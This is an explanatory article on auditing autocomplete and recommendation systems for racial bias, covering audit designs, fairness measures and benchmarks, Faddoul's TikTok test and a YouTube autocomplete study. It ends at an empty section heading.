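# Auditing recommendation and autocomplete systems for racial bias

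## How suggestion systems work and what it means to audit one

A suggestion system is software that proposes queries, content, people or adverts to users of a website or app. Autocomplete, for example, lists full queries in a search box as a person types, while a recommender fills a feed with videos or suggests accounts to follow. To audit such a system, researchers choose or record inputs, collect the resulting suggestions and compare them. An audit for racial bias compares suggestions across racial or ethnic groups, which may appear in the queries, among the people recommended or among the system's users.

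Most auditors work outside the companies and see neither the code nor the data. They type queries into the search box, or they run sock puppets, which are accounts or browser profiles that pose as ordinary users. How much they can infer from the suggestions depends on how the system generated them.

### How autocomplete builds its list

*Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps of traditional autocomplete, which engineers call retrieve-and-rank. The software first takes the prefix, the letters typed so far, and pulls candidate queries from logs of past searches or from a product catalogue. A ranking model then scores the candidates for relevance and popularity and keeps the top few. In an example from Google, someone who types "best star trek" gets common completions such as "best star trek series" and "best star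 trek episodes".

Google orders autocomplete predictions by popularity, the language of the query, the place it comes from, current trends and the person's own past searches. It cautions that the list is not simply the most common queries on a topic. On YouTube, predictions can also draw on the videos a person has watched, and YouTube's *Find videos faster* warns that they may be personal even for someone who has signed out. An auditor who opens a fresh browser window therefore may not get a neutral list.

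Some candidate suggestions come from what users post. TikTok places suggested searches on videos and above their comments, and says it draws them from the comments and from what viewers search for after watching. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues, 2025) collected such suggestions from 110 videos by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers. On one day, 18 of the 23 suggestions on one influencer's videos concerned her relationships, although the videos did not mention a partner. Users can also influence suggestions deliberately. During the 2024 Super Bowl, people repeatedly posted comments about two Palestinian journalists under entertainment videos, and "Bisan and Motaz NFL" appeared as a suggested search. The Dutch study did not examine race, but commenters' prejudice could produce suggestions on a Black creator's video in the same way.

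Filters then remove some of the candidates. Google uses automated systems to block predictions that are hateful, violent, sexually explicit, disparaging or dangerous, and its staff remove violations the systems miss, along with close variants. One rule bars predictions that accuse a group of serious malevolent acts without well-established evidence. Google allows exceptions, such as for predictions with an educational or historical context. The filters affect only the suggestions, so anyone can still type the full query and get results.

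Filtering makes it hard to interpret an unanswered query, one for which the system shows no suggestion, or none about the group. According to YouTube, a suggestion may be missing because the term is unpopular or too new, users reported the suggestion, the term breaches policy, or a rule about insulting or sensitive terms next to a name applied. If a search box completes "why are" plus one group's name but offers nothing for another's, an outsider can't tell from the blank whether few people search for the second group or the company blocked completions about it because so many were abusive.

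Language models now write some suggestions. Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, in 2020. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing*, suggestions for the most frequent prefixes still usually came from past queries, while the model generated whole phrases in real time. VentureBeat's *Microsoft details how it improved Bing's autosuggest recommendations with AI* (2020) reported that these phrases did not have to match anything in earlier data. The March 2025 version of Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* lists "natural language generation technology" alongside popularity, search history, trends, location and language.

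Google's practice is less clear. The company says ordinary autocomplete reflects real searches, but that individual words and phrases may also come from word patterns across the web. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a redesigned search box with "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete", but did not explain how the company generates or filters them.

Yuan and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, measured how often autocomplete produces harmful suggestions when a language model writes the entire list. Their system serves a search engine for mobile apps. In a live test on 10% of traffic, people typed 5.44% fewer characters than with the existing system, which gives companies a commercial reason to switch. In an offline test on 50,000 prefixes, weighted by traffic, the older log-based system offered at least one suggestion for 84.6% of requests, and a safety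 classifier flagged something in the list for 0.37% of requests. A large and a compact language model offered suggestions for 93.0% and 93.7% of requests, with flags on 0.65% and 0.72%. Wider coverage explains only part of that rise. Among requests that received a list, the flagged share works out at 0.44% for the older system and at 0.70% and 0.77% for the two models. The flags cover any breach of the company's safety policy, so the figures do not isolate racial content. They do suggest that the findings of audits of log-based autocomplete may not hold for systems that replace it with a language model. A company that uses such a model also cannot answer every complaint by pointing to what its users search for.

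### How a recommender can divide users by race without recording it

A recommender usually has no query, so it relies on users' behaviour. TikTok's "For You" feed, for example, uses signals such as past interactions and watch history, according to Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok*. One long-established technique is collaborative filtering, in which the software finds users whose histories resemble yours and shows you what they watched that you have not.

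An invented example shows how race can affect recommendations. Ann, Beth and Carol live in a segregated city and use the same video platform, which holds no data on race.

| User | Race and district (not in the data) | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Black, east side | East-side news, east-side school football, a cooking show, a warehouse job opening |
| Beth | Black, east side | East-side news, east-side school football, a cooking show |
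| Carol | White, west side | West-side news, west-side school football, a cooking show, an electrician's apprenticeship |

The similarity of two users is the number of videos both have watched divided by the number of different videos either has watched. Beth and Ann share three videos out of four, so their similarity is 0.75. Beth and Carol share one out of six, so theirs is about 0.17. The platform scores each video Beth has not seen by her similarity to the user who watched it. The warehouse job video scores 0.75 and the apprenticeship video about 0.17, so Beth sees the warehouse job first. If she had watched the two west-side channels instead of the east-side ones, the two scores would have been swapped.

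The gap can widen when people follow the suggestions. If Beth watches the warehouse video, her similarity to Ann rises to 4/4 and her similarity to Carol falls to 1/7, about 0.14, so the system becomes less likely to suggest the apprenticeship to her. Large platforms replace this counting with numerical profiles that a model learns from millions of users, and they mix in other signals, but people with overlapping histories still tend to get similar suggestions. TikTok gave this kind of explanation in 2020, after a researcher noticed that the accounts it suggested looked like the account he had just followed.

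In the example, residential segregation influenced the suggestions through viewing history. A race signal is any information available to the platform that may indicate race, such as a name, a photograph, a place or a browsing history. Software can respond to a race signal without having a variable for race, so reading the code would not expose the problem. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) made this point in *Auditing Algorithms* with a mock line of code that triggers illegal discrimination whenever a user's race is not Caucasian. They observed that no company's software will contain such a line, and that the harm may lie in the combination of an algorithm with its data. To find that harm, someone has to give the system inputs and examine the outputs.

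### Why race became a concern

In 2011 Safiya Umoja Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography on the first page. That search led to her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*, in which she compared the results for Black girls and white girls. She argued that search engines reproduce the prejudices of their makers and of society, and that commercial interests shape what they display. She placed the main responsibility for reform on companies and governments. Google's results for "black girls" had changed by the time the book appeared, which shows how quickly a finding about a live system can go out of date.

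Striking individual cases still drive much of the public debate. In August 2026, users accused Google's Gemini model of bias between nationalities, as Euronews reported in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). The same month, the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra reproduced an Islamophobic AI-written answer from Google to the query "am alone with a muslim". Replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce the same harm, but Mitra notes in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) that other people had reported similar answers about other religions and identities. The difference might be due to place, time, the individual user or randomness in the model's output. Both disputes concern AI answers rather than autocomplete, but a screenshot of a search suggestion raises the same doubt. Sandvig and colleagues argued in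 2014 that, because platforms personalise, one person's trial and error can catch some harms but cannot establish a pattern across users.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

Social scientists already had a method for establishing patterns of discrimination. In the 1970s the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies of the housing market. Pairs of testers, matched in every relevant respect except race, asked about the same homes, and researchers compared how they were treated. The testers were the method's weakness, because two people always differ in more than one way, and testers who know the study's purpose may subtly bring about the result they expect.

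Correspondence tests avoid both problems by sending written applications or inquiries instead of people. In hiring studies, researchers write equivalent résumés, randomly assign each one a name such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies from real employers. Since only the name differs systematically, a gap in replies is evidence that employers reacted to the name. The results are often simple percentages, which is useful when the findings end up in court. The method also raises an ethical problem, because employers and landlords spend time on the study without knowing about it or consenting. Researchers have generally accepted this when the discrimination being studied is serious.

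Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this approach to internet platforms. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. An algorithm audit typically targets one dominant company, requires software built for that company's site, and is likely to meet resistance from the company, so they compared such audits to investigative reporting. They described five audit designs.

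| Type of audit | What the researcher does | What it can observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reads the platform's code | The written rules and the inputs they use | Secrecy; behaviour depends on data as well as code |
| User survey | Asks users what they see, or collects their searches and results with consent | What people with real histories receive | Cannot isolate causes; needs a diverse sample |
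| Scraping | Sends repeated requests by script | Outputs for a large number of requests | Does not vary the user; may breach terms of service |
| Sock puppet | Runs programs that pose as users | The effect of traits and behaviour that the researcher assigns | Deception, false data and legal risk |
| Crowdsourced | Recruits people to carry out set tasks | Outputs for human testers in many places | Cost; false data if testers play a role |

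Scraping is more useful for auditing autocomplete than the table suggests. Sandvig and colleagues counted it as a design without experimental manipulation. It doesn't manipulate the user, but a script can vary the query by inserting one group's name after another into an otherwise fixed sentence. Recommenders respond to users' histories, which researchers can control with sock puppets but not in a survey of real users. However, a sock puppet may not behave as any real person does. Surveys can capture real experience, but memory is unreliable, and Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates of up to 50% when people report on behaviour that carries social pressure. Many people are also reluctant to discuss race with a researcher. Software that records the screen, with the user's consent, avoids relying on memory but still requires a racially and economically diverse sample.

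In 2014 the team considered crowdsourcing the most promising design, largely because of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which criminalises unauthorised access to computers. They feared that using a program to act as a user might break that law, but thought that hiring people to do the same work probably would not. European law has since given researchers another option. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from Bing, according to a Microsoft notice in GESIS's *Change History*. Access remains patchy, however. TikTok's research interface did not include suggested searches when Annabell and colleagues examined it, so researchers had to collect them from the outside.

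Whichever design they use, auditors go through much the same stages. They first decide which racial difference to measure and choose a benchmark, the standard for judging whether an output is biased, such as equal rates for all groups. For autocomplete, they write query templates, fixed frames such as "why are [group]", and select the group terms to insert. For a recommender, they give each sock puppet a race signal and a behaviour policy, the rule by which it decides what to watch, like, follow or skip. They then collect the output, keeping the unanswered queries, and judge which suggestions are biased or measure how prominently the system shows people of each race. Before attributing a difference to race, they check whether location, earlier activity or chance could explain it. Twin accounts, set up and run identically, show how much results vary by chance. If twins differ in 20 of every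 100 videos, a difference of 20 between a "Black" and a "white" account is not evidence of bias. Finally, they repeat the audit at a later date and in other regions, since the company may have changed the system.

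## Choosing which racial bias to measure

Racial bias in a suggestion system can harm the people the items are about, the system's users or those who supply the items, and harm to each group needs a different measurement. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) calls these groups subjects, consumers and providers.

### Three questions and their formulas

| Question | Measure | Invented example |
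|---|---|---|
| What do suggestions say about a group? | Portrayal gap = share of queries about group A that bring up an offensive suggestion − the same share for group B | 12 of 100 queries against 5 of 100: 7 points |
| Do users who appear to be of different races see different things? | User gap = share of the feed that one kind of item fills for accounts that appear to belong to group A − the same share for group B | Management jobs fill 10% of one feed and 25% of the other: −15 points |
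| Do people of different races get different exposure? | Exposure ratio = group A's share of the slots ÷ its share under the chosen benchmark | 10% of slots against a benchmark of 20%: 0.5 |

The portrayal gap depends on who decides what is offensive, and also on the denominator. Suppose an auditor types 100 queries about each of two groups. The search box shows suggestions for 40 of the queries about group A, 10 of them with offensive suggestions, and for 80 of the queries about group B, 16 of them with offensive suggestions. Group A has the higher offensive rate per answered query (25% against 20%) but the lower rate per query typed (10% against 16%). Filters leave many queries unanswered, so reporting both rates is safer. Counting insults also misses some misrepresentation. For example, Ekstrand and colleagues cite a search page with a row of "Famous Cherokee Indians", most of whom had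 no documented Cherokee ancestry.

The user gap resembles an old form of housing discrimination, in which US estate agents steered minority buyers towards a limited set of neighbourhoods. Click rates are a poor measure of this gap, because people can click only on what they see. Beth, in the earlier example, might click on the warehouse job, and the platform would count her as satisfied even though she never learned about the apprenticeship. To find out whether race itself changes the feed, an auditor must also keep behaviour the same across accounts.

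A system with no user gap may still serve some people worse. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) studied the image searches of a panel of US residents. Using a statistical model, they estimated that Black participants included the word "Black" in roughly 10% of their searches for pictures of people, compared with roughly 1% for other participants. They suggest that some users may need the extra word to find results that represent them.

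A creator's exposure depends on where they appear in a list as well as whether they appear. If attention to a list of four falls off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, a Black creator in last place holds 25% of the slots but gets only 12% of the attention. Auditors can average exposure over many lists, since a creator missing from one may top the next. Averaging works less well for portrayal, because a balanced page shown to one user does not correct the impression left on another who sees only white chief executives.

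A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a platform makes no offensive suggestions and has equal numbers of Black and white users, and equal numbers of Black and white creators. If it shows each user only creators of their own race, each group of creators gets half the slots, so the exposure ratio is 1, but the user gap is 100 points. If it instead shows everyone the same feed, with 90% of slots going to white creators, the user gap is zero, but the exposure ratio for Black creators is 0.2.

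Facebook's adverts are a real example of a large user gap without any insult. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought adverts for lists of the year's best albums and aimed them at the same audience of Black and white users. The audience reached was 45% white for the general list, 80% white for the country music list and 13% white for the hip-hop list. The researchers accept that this might be Facebook's relevance system working as intended. They were more troubled that their adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience over 70% white, while those for janitor jobs reached one over 75% Black.

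### How the benchmark changes the verdict

Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for a systematic departure from some target and "unfairness" for a moral or legal judgement about that departure. The auditor has to choose the target, which Gleason and colleagues say must be "normatively defensible". Auditors of suggestion systems mostly have four targets to choose from.

Equal rates across groups are a suitable standard for the portrayal gap, since it is hard to see why a search box should offer more insults about one race than another. The standard is harder to apply to exposure. Gleason and colleagues rated the people in image results on a ten-point skin tone scale, where 1 is the lightest, and found averages of 3.19 for Google and 2.99 for Bing. They had no population figures for that scale, so they compared the averages with its midpoint, 5.5. Both averages were much lighter, but the midpoint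 may not be the average skin tone of Americans.

Auditors can also compare suggestions with what users search for, and count autocomplete as biased if hostile suggestions are more common than hostile searches. Outsiders rarely have the search counts, and Google advises against comparing autocomplete with Google Trends, its public tool for tracking the popularity of searches. Autocomplete can also repeat a prejudice and still count as unbiased by this measure, if enough users' searches express it.

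For a recommender that can only show what people have uploaded, the make-up of the available content is a fairer standard than a real-world benchmark, and the two can give different results. *An Image of Society* (2021) compared image search results for occupations with the US workforce, and found that people of colour made up 16% of the results for one occupation but 22% of its workers. If only 16% of the available photographs of that occupation showed people of colour, the search results would match the available content but still underrepresent people of colour relative to the workforce.

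Finally, an auditor can compare a personalised feed with a non-personalised one, usually a chronological list of posts from the accounts a user follows. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) did this for political content on X. Its amplification ratio is 0% when a type of content is equally common in both feeds and positive when it is more common in the algorithmic feed. Where a platform lacks a non-personalised feed, researchers can model one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) treats users as following the accounts they recently engaged with, and divides their attention among those accounts according to how much each one posts.

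A chronological feed is not neutral, however. It favours people who post constantly, and *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) notes that this made Twitter's open to spam. It also depends on whom the user follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) instead used as its baseline the feed its sock puppets received before TikTok began to show them markedly more of what they liked.

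In an invented example, Black creators receive 18% of the recommendations on a video platform. They make up 25% of creators but upload only 15% of the videos. They account for 18% of searches for creators by name. They account for only 12% of a chronological feed, because the white creators people follow post more often.

| Benchmark | Expected share | Exposure ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
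| Equal exposure per creator | 25% | 0.72 | Too little exposure |
| What users search for | 18% | 1.00 | No bias |
| Available videos | 15% | 1.20 | More than their share |
| Chronological feed | 12% | 1.50 | Much more than their share |

The recommendations are the same in every row. If the complaint is that the recommender ranks existing videos too low, the available videos are the natural benchmark. But if Black creators upload less because the platform gave them little exposure in the past and some gave up, that benchmark won't show this harm. Auditors should therefore choose a benchmark before they see the data and report how the result changes under at least one other.

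### Do suggestions mirror users, and does that excuse the platform?

Companies often reply to such findings that their systems reflect what users do. In 2013, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, Google described its suggestions as "a reflection of the search activity of all web users" and of indexed web pages. Its current help page adds that predictions are not assertions of fact or opinion. A serious argument for this position is that if many people type a prejudiced question, the prejudice exists whether or not the search box displays it, and hiding it lets a company decide which questions look normal. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) even relied on this reflection, collecting stereotypes from autocomplete because people give more politically correct answers when asked directly. For recommenders, the argument is that tastes can differ by race. If hip-hop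 has a disproportionately Black audience, delivering adverts for it equally across races would mean showing many people of all races adverts they do not want.

However, suggestions also reach people who never had the thought, and the company decides what to count, what to block and where to place the rest. The same study of stereotypes found that Google had disabled completions for some frequently targeted groups, and that most of the offensive completions came from Yahoo. The two companies' users may differ somewhat, but filtering probably explains much of the difference. A company that already filters out some of what its users type cannot easily claim that the remaining suggestions simply reflect their searches.

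A 2013 German case shows that a company can be liable for a suggestion even when it accurately reflects what users search for. Google's autocomplete had added "Scientology" and "fraud" to the complainants' names. According to Panopticon's *Google* (2013), other users searched for these words most often alongside the names. Germany's Federal Court of Justice nevertheless treated Google as a creator of content rather than an intermediary, according to WILMap's *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, only to prevent further breaches once someone notified it of an unlawful one.

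US law is less settled. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok, by choosing what to recommend to specific users, "is engaged in its own first-party speech", Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The court found that this speech falls outside Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts. Some judges on another appeals court have since taken a similar view, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, but the Supreme Court has declined to address the question. None of these cases concerned race, but they suggest that a platform could still be liable even if an audit shows that its system only reflects existing bias.

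### What evidence could tell amplification from reflection

It matters whether a system amplifies its users' bias or merely passes it on, because the remedies differ. Retraining a ranking model will do little if the model only reproduces what users do. *Lecture II* (2024) points out that amplification "presupposes a baseline against which it can be measured". Ideally, auditors would compare how often a behaviour occurs among users with how often it occurs in the output. If 10% of searches about a group are hostile and 30% of suggestions are, the system has amplified the hostility threefold. Outsiders seldom know the rate among users, so they look for situations in which either the users or the system changes while the other stays the same.

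Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software or users' reactions skewed the audiences for adverts. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that users saw a blank white square, and ran them in otherwise identical adverts. Across all US users, the adverts with hidden masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with hidden feminine pictures. Users could not react to pictures they could not see, which strongly suggests that Facebook's software classified the images and steered the adverts itself. The team also swapped visible pictures during a run, and the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although click rates hardly changed. Facebook's classifier may have learned its associations from earlier users, but these audiences' clicks did not cause the skew. The experiments varied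 gender, but the method would work equally well for pictures that signal race.

Researchers can also switch real users to another feed and see what changes. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a team did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election by replacing the usual feed with a chronological one. Sock puppets can read both feeds from the same account, but their activity in one may affect what the other shows.

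Puppets also have no preferences of their own. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes calling a topic amplified only if people who place little value on it systematically consume it. By that definition, a puppet that clicks on every racist video the platform offers can show that recommendations can lead to such videos, but not that the platform leads unwilling people to watch them.

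### Marc Faddoul's TikTok test

In February 2020 Marc Faddoul, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a new TikTok account and looked at which accounts TikTok suggested each time he followed someone. When he followed a Black man, TikTok suggested more Black men, and when he followed a white man with a beard, it suggested more bearded white men. On Twitter, Faddoul (2020) called these "face-based" filter bubbles and wrote that TikTok also adapted its suggestions to hair style, age and visible disability.

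TikTok replied that it could not replicate similar results, and that its suggestions were based on user behaviour: "users who follow account A also follow account B". This method, called collaborative filtering, does not require photographs. Faddoul thought it more likely that TikTok extracted features from profile pictures, but conceded that collaborative filtering might explain what he saw. He also told BuzzFeed News that his evidence was anecdotal.

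Attempts to repeat the test gave mixed results. BuzzFeed News used a new account to follow a woman in a hijab and a Black woman, and TikTok suggested others like them. Vox's *There's something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020) reported that its journalists repeated some of Faddoul's searches and also got lookalikes, though not always the same accounts. When they followed other accounts at random, the suggestions often shared an interest, such as Broadway musicals or pets, but no obvious physical resemblance. At least one Twitter user could not reproduce the pattern. TikTok also failed to reproduce it, but that result is hard to weigh because the company published no details of its attempt.

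The test supports only the claim that, on those days, following certain people led TikTok to suggest others who looked like them. Chance is a poor explanation for some of the runs. If Black men held 10% of the accounts TikTok might suggest, five random picks would all be Black men once in 100,000 tries. If white people held 70%, all five would be white about one time in six, so a run of white faces is much weaker evidence against chance. Because Faddoul did not sample accounts systematically, the test cannot show how common the pattern was across TikTok.

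His stronger claim, that TikTok matched faces, does not follow. Suppose 60% of a Black comedian's followers also follow a second Black comedian, and 5% follow a white one. Collaborative filtering would suggest the second Black comedian, and so would software that compared photographs. The resemblance would be real in both cases, so it can't establish that TikTok matched faces.

The test also did not measure a user gap, because Faddoul varied the race of the person he followed, not his own apparent race. Boeker and Urman (2022) later found in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* that following influenced recommended posts more than liking or viewing time did, so a follow can matter a great deal whoever makes it. To measure exposure, Faddoul would have needed a benchmark and a count of how often TikTok suggested Black creators overall. Even if TikTok suggested them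 only to people who already followed Black creators, they might still receive their full share.

Faddoul worried that if the most popular creators were white and each led users to more white creators, creators of colour would struggle to gain followers, whether the cause was faces or shared audiences. That is plausible. In the simulation in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), recommenders amplified existing bias round by round, and more strongly for women, who were the minority in the data. The AI Incident Database lists the incident as *TikTok's "Suggested Accounts" Algorithm Allegedly Reinforced Racial Bias through Feedback Loops*, but neither Faddoul nor the reporters tracked any creator's following over time.

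A picture swap like Ali and colleagues' could have tested the claim about faces. Some creators would replace their portraits with landscapes while a matched set kept theirs, and new accounts would follow both sets before and after the change. If the suggestions stopped resembling the creators who had changed their pictures but still resembled the others, TikTok was probably using the photographs. If the resemblance persisted in both sets well after the swap, shared followers would be the better explanation.

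## Writing and sampling the queries

An autocomplete audit can find only what its queries bring up, so the choice of queries affects the result. The usual method goes back to *Why do white people have thin lips* (2013), for which the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts typed combinations of question words and identity terms into Google, such as "why do black" and "should jews". They collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 social groups and sorted them by the qualities mentioned. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned their appearance or behaviour, while questions about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. According to Baker's *In the press*, the groups with the most negative stereotypes were men, Black people and gay people.

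Later auditors kept the basic design and put every group term into every query template. Because the rest of the query stays the same, a difference between the suggestions for two groups must come from the group term or from something outside the query, such as chance, time or place.

### Choosing terms and templates

Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, used this design to compare what YouTube suggests about white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. For each group, they used the bare label ("Asian") and the label followed by "person", "man", "boy", "woman" or "girl", each in singular and plural, for a total of 12 terms. They put each term into seven templates, adjusting the grammar for plurals. Four templates open a question ("is a", "does a", "can a", "should a") and three open a statement ("a … is", "a … can", "a … should").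 This produced 84 queries per group and 336 in all.

The wording of a template influences which topics come up, since "should" invites advice and "can" invites remarks about ability. Talent was the largest category in the YouTube results, with suggestions such as "white girl can sing", probably in part because some templates contained "can". None of the templates contained "why", so the results are not directly comparable with those of Baker and Potts. A template such as "why are [group] so" presupposes a trait. It is likely to bring up more stereotypes than a neutral template, but it reveals less about what someone with an innocent question would see. Reporting the results separately for each template makes these effects visible.

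YouTube's suggestions did not always follow the template either. "Does a Black man" produced "how to do a black man bun", and "White men can" produced "white men can't jump", the title of a 1992 film. Auditors should therefore save the typed query next to each suggestion, because they can't reliably work out the query from the suggestion alone.

Some group terms have other meanings, which a small trial run can reveal. Many of YouTube's suggestions, for example, used "white" and "black" as colours. Ha and colleagues followed a rule from Baker and Potts and kept only suggestions that referred to people, which removed 233 of 534 (44%).

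Deleting irrelevant suggestions does not fully correct for the other meanings of "black" and "white." A search box shows a limited number of suggestions, so completions about black holes or white noise can push out completions about people, which does not happen with "Hispanic." Typing "black people" instead of "black" mostly avoids this, but it misses suggestions that users see while typing other queries. For example, someone asking whether black holes are dangerous first types "are black" and sees whatever the box suggests at that point. An audit can include both forms to cover these suggestions as well.

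Auditors also need to record queries that return no relevant suggestions, and to note whether the box was empty or showed only suggestions about something else. Ha and colleagues put both cases in one category. A failed request can also look like an empty box. *suggests*, a free program by Ronald Robertson for auditing autocomplete on Google and Bing, waits about a second between some queries because search engines block scripts that run faster. If a script types all the queries about one group last and the site blocks it halfway through, that group will appear to have fewer suggestions. Typing the queries in random order spreads such failures across groups.

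### What YouTube suggested about four racial groups

Ha and colleagues collected their data in July and August 2023. A script opened YouTube in Chrome's incognito mode without logging in, typed one query, saved the suggestions and closed the window, so that earlier queries would not influence later ones. They repeated this using a virtual private network to make the computer appear to be in New Jersey, California, Georgia, Texas and Washington in turn. They collected the suggestions in three waves a few days apart, and then reduced the combined results in steps.

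| Step | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| Merge the three waves and five states | 534 |
| Remove suggestions that do not refer to people | 301 |
| Count a suggestion once if several queries produced it | 241 |
| Remove miscellaneous suggestions that fit no theme | 217 |

The four groups differed greatly in how many of their 84 queries brought up at least one suggestion about them.

| Group | Queries answered | Share of 84 | Different suggestions | Suggestions per answered query |
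|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36 | 43% | 99 | 2.8 |
| Black | 35 | 42% | 95 | 2.7 |
| Asian | 17 | 20% | 37 | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 8% | 10 | 1.4 |

The researchers interpreted the suggestions by watching about ten of the top videos for each one, and grouped the suggestions into 13 themes. Black people were the subject of all the suggestions about personal hygiene (6), lack of money (4) and inappropriate behaviour (4), and of 9 of the 11 about aggression. Asian people were the subject of 17 of the 28 suggestions that the team classed as ethnic humour, most of which led to sketches by the comedian Steven He. White people were the subject of 34 of the 47 about talent, some flattering and some mocking.

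The smallest themes are weak evidence on their own. Three of the six hygiene suggestions are about how often a Black man or woman should wash their hair or beard, so they are nearly the same suggestion. The researchers accept that Black people looking for advice on textured hair may have prompted these suggestions. Videos also sometimes changed the meaning of a suggestion. "Black woman can't buy a dress" sounds like a slur about poverty, but the top video shows shop staff treating a Black customer worse than a white one.

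The researchers also found "do white lives matter" among the suggestions but no equivalent for Black Lives Matter. They attribute the absence to YouTube's "removal" of such references, but their data cannot establish that. The phrase may instead be missing because few people type it as a question or because other completions of "do blacks" ranked higher.

The high match rates between states are also weaker evidence of consistency than they appear. The team used New Jersey as the reference because it produced the most suggestions, and reported that results matched it 97.32% of the time in Texas, 95.54% in Georgia, 91.67% in California and 86.61% in Washington. These figures equal 327, 321, 308 and 291 of the 336 queries, so the researchers probably compared the states query by query. If so, two blank results would count as a match, and blanks were common because only 95 of the 336 queries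 brought up anything about the group in question. If all 45 of Washington's mismatches fell among those 95, the two states would differ on nearly half of them. The true share is probably lower, but an audit should report agreement among answered queries rather than all queries.

### Why so few queries about Hispanic people got answers

Ha and colleagues conclude that YouTube "under-represents minoritized racial groups" in its suggestions, and that videos featuring white and Black people are more visible. The first claim does not fit the figures for Black people, because queries about them got suggestions almost as often as queries about white people. The second goes beyond the data, because the study counted suggestions, not how often YouTube showed videos of each group. The gap for Asian and Hispanic people is real, but it has at least three other possible explanations.

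The word an audit uses for a group may not be the one people search for most. The researchers point out that people may search for "Latino" or "Mexican" more often than "Hispanic", and their data support this. "A Hispanic should" brought up "all latino accents", and the queries about white people brought up "do white girls like latinos". They also cite an earlier audit in which Yahoo offered many completions about Latinos, a lot of them negative. Similarly, people may search for "Korean" or "Chinese" where the audit typed "Asian".

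Low search volume could also explain the missing suggestions. Few people are likely to start a YouTube search with "should a Hispanic girl", and some of those most interested in the topic may search in Spanish. Autocomplete could return no suggestions for a rare phrase even if it treats all groups alike.

The blanks could also come from filtering. In 2020, The Markup reported that Google's keyword tool for advertisers suggested pornographic phrases containing "black girls", although the tool had a filter for adult content. Google said it was updating its systems so that these suggestions would no longer appear. An auditor who tested a system after such a change might think it neglected the group, when in fact abusive suggestions had been removed. YouTube could have removed suggestions for some of the "Hispanic" queries in the same way.

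A follow-up could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Additional queries | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | The same 84 queries with "Latino", "Latina" and "Mexican" | Many more answers |
| Low search volume | The same templates with uncommon but harmless terms, such as "plumber" | About as many blanks as for "Hispanic" |
| Filtering | Harmless topics and typical stereotypes for the same group, such as "[group] recipes" and "are [group] lazy" | Answers for the harmless topics, blanks for the stereotypes |

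None of these results would be conclusive. For example, harmless topics may get more answers only because more people search for them. But if "Latino" got answers for 35 of its 84 queries, the finding about Hispanic people would largely disappear, and a script could check this in a few minutes.

If an audit uses two terms for the same group, the auditor has to decide whether to pool the results. Suppose each term is used in 84 queries, and 30 are answered for "Latino" but only 7 for "Hispanic". Pooling them gives 37 of 168, or 22%, which makes the group look badly served because the auditor included an unpopular synonym. Counting a template as answered if either term returns something avoids that problem, but gives this group two chances where others had one. The fairest approach is to use the same number of synonyms for every group, adding "Caucasian" to "white" and "African-American" to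 "Black", and to report each term separately.

### What removing duplicates discards

In the YouTube study, autocomplete suggested "how often should a black man wash his hair" for "Should a Black", "Should a Black man" and "A Black man should". The researchers counted it once, as earlier studies had done with duplicates. This suited their aim of describing the range of themes, but it makes the data less useful for measuring how often users would see a stereotype.

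Removing duplicate suggestions can make insults seem more common for one group than another, even when users typing the queries would see them equally often for both. Suppose six queries about one group each return one suggestion. Three return the same insult, and the other three return different harmless suggestions. Half of the queries return an insult, but removing duplicates lowers the share to one in four suggestions, or 25%. If six queries about another group return three different insults and three different harmless suggestions, that group's share stays at 50%.

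Merging the waves and states has a similar effect. The team made 15 collections, and a suggestion that appeared in only one counts as much as one that appeared in all 15. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this kept them from prioritizing the more stable suggestions. The merged list also omits position, so the first suggestion in the box counts the same as the last.

If each row of the file records one appearance of a suggestion, with its query, position, date and place, the auditor can use the same file to study themes, with duplicates removed, and to estimate exposure, with duplicates included. The auditor can also count the rows for each suggestion to see which findings depend on a single appearance.

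### Do people actually type these queries?

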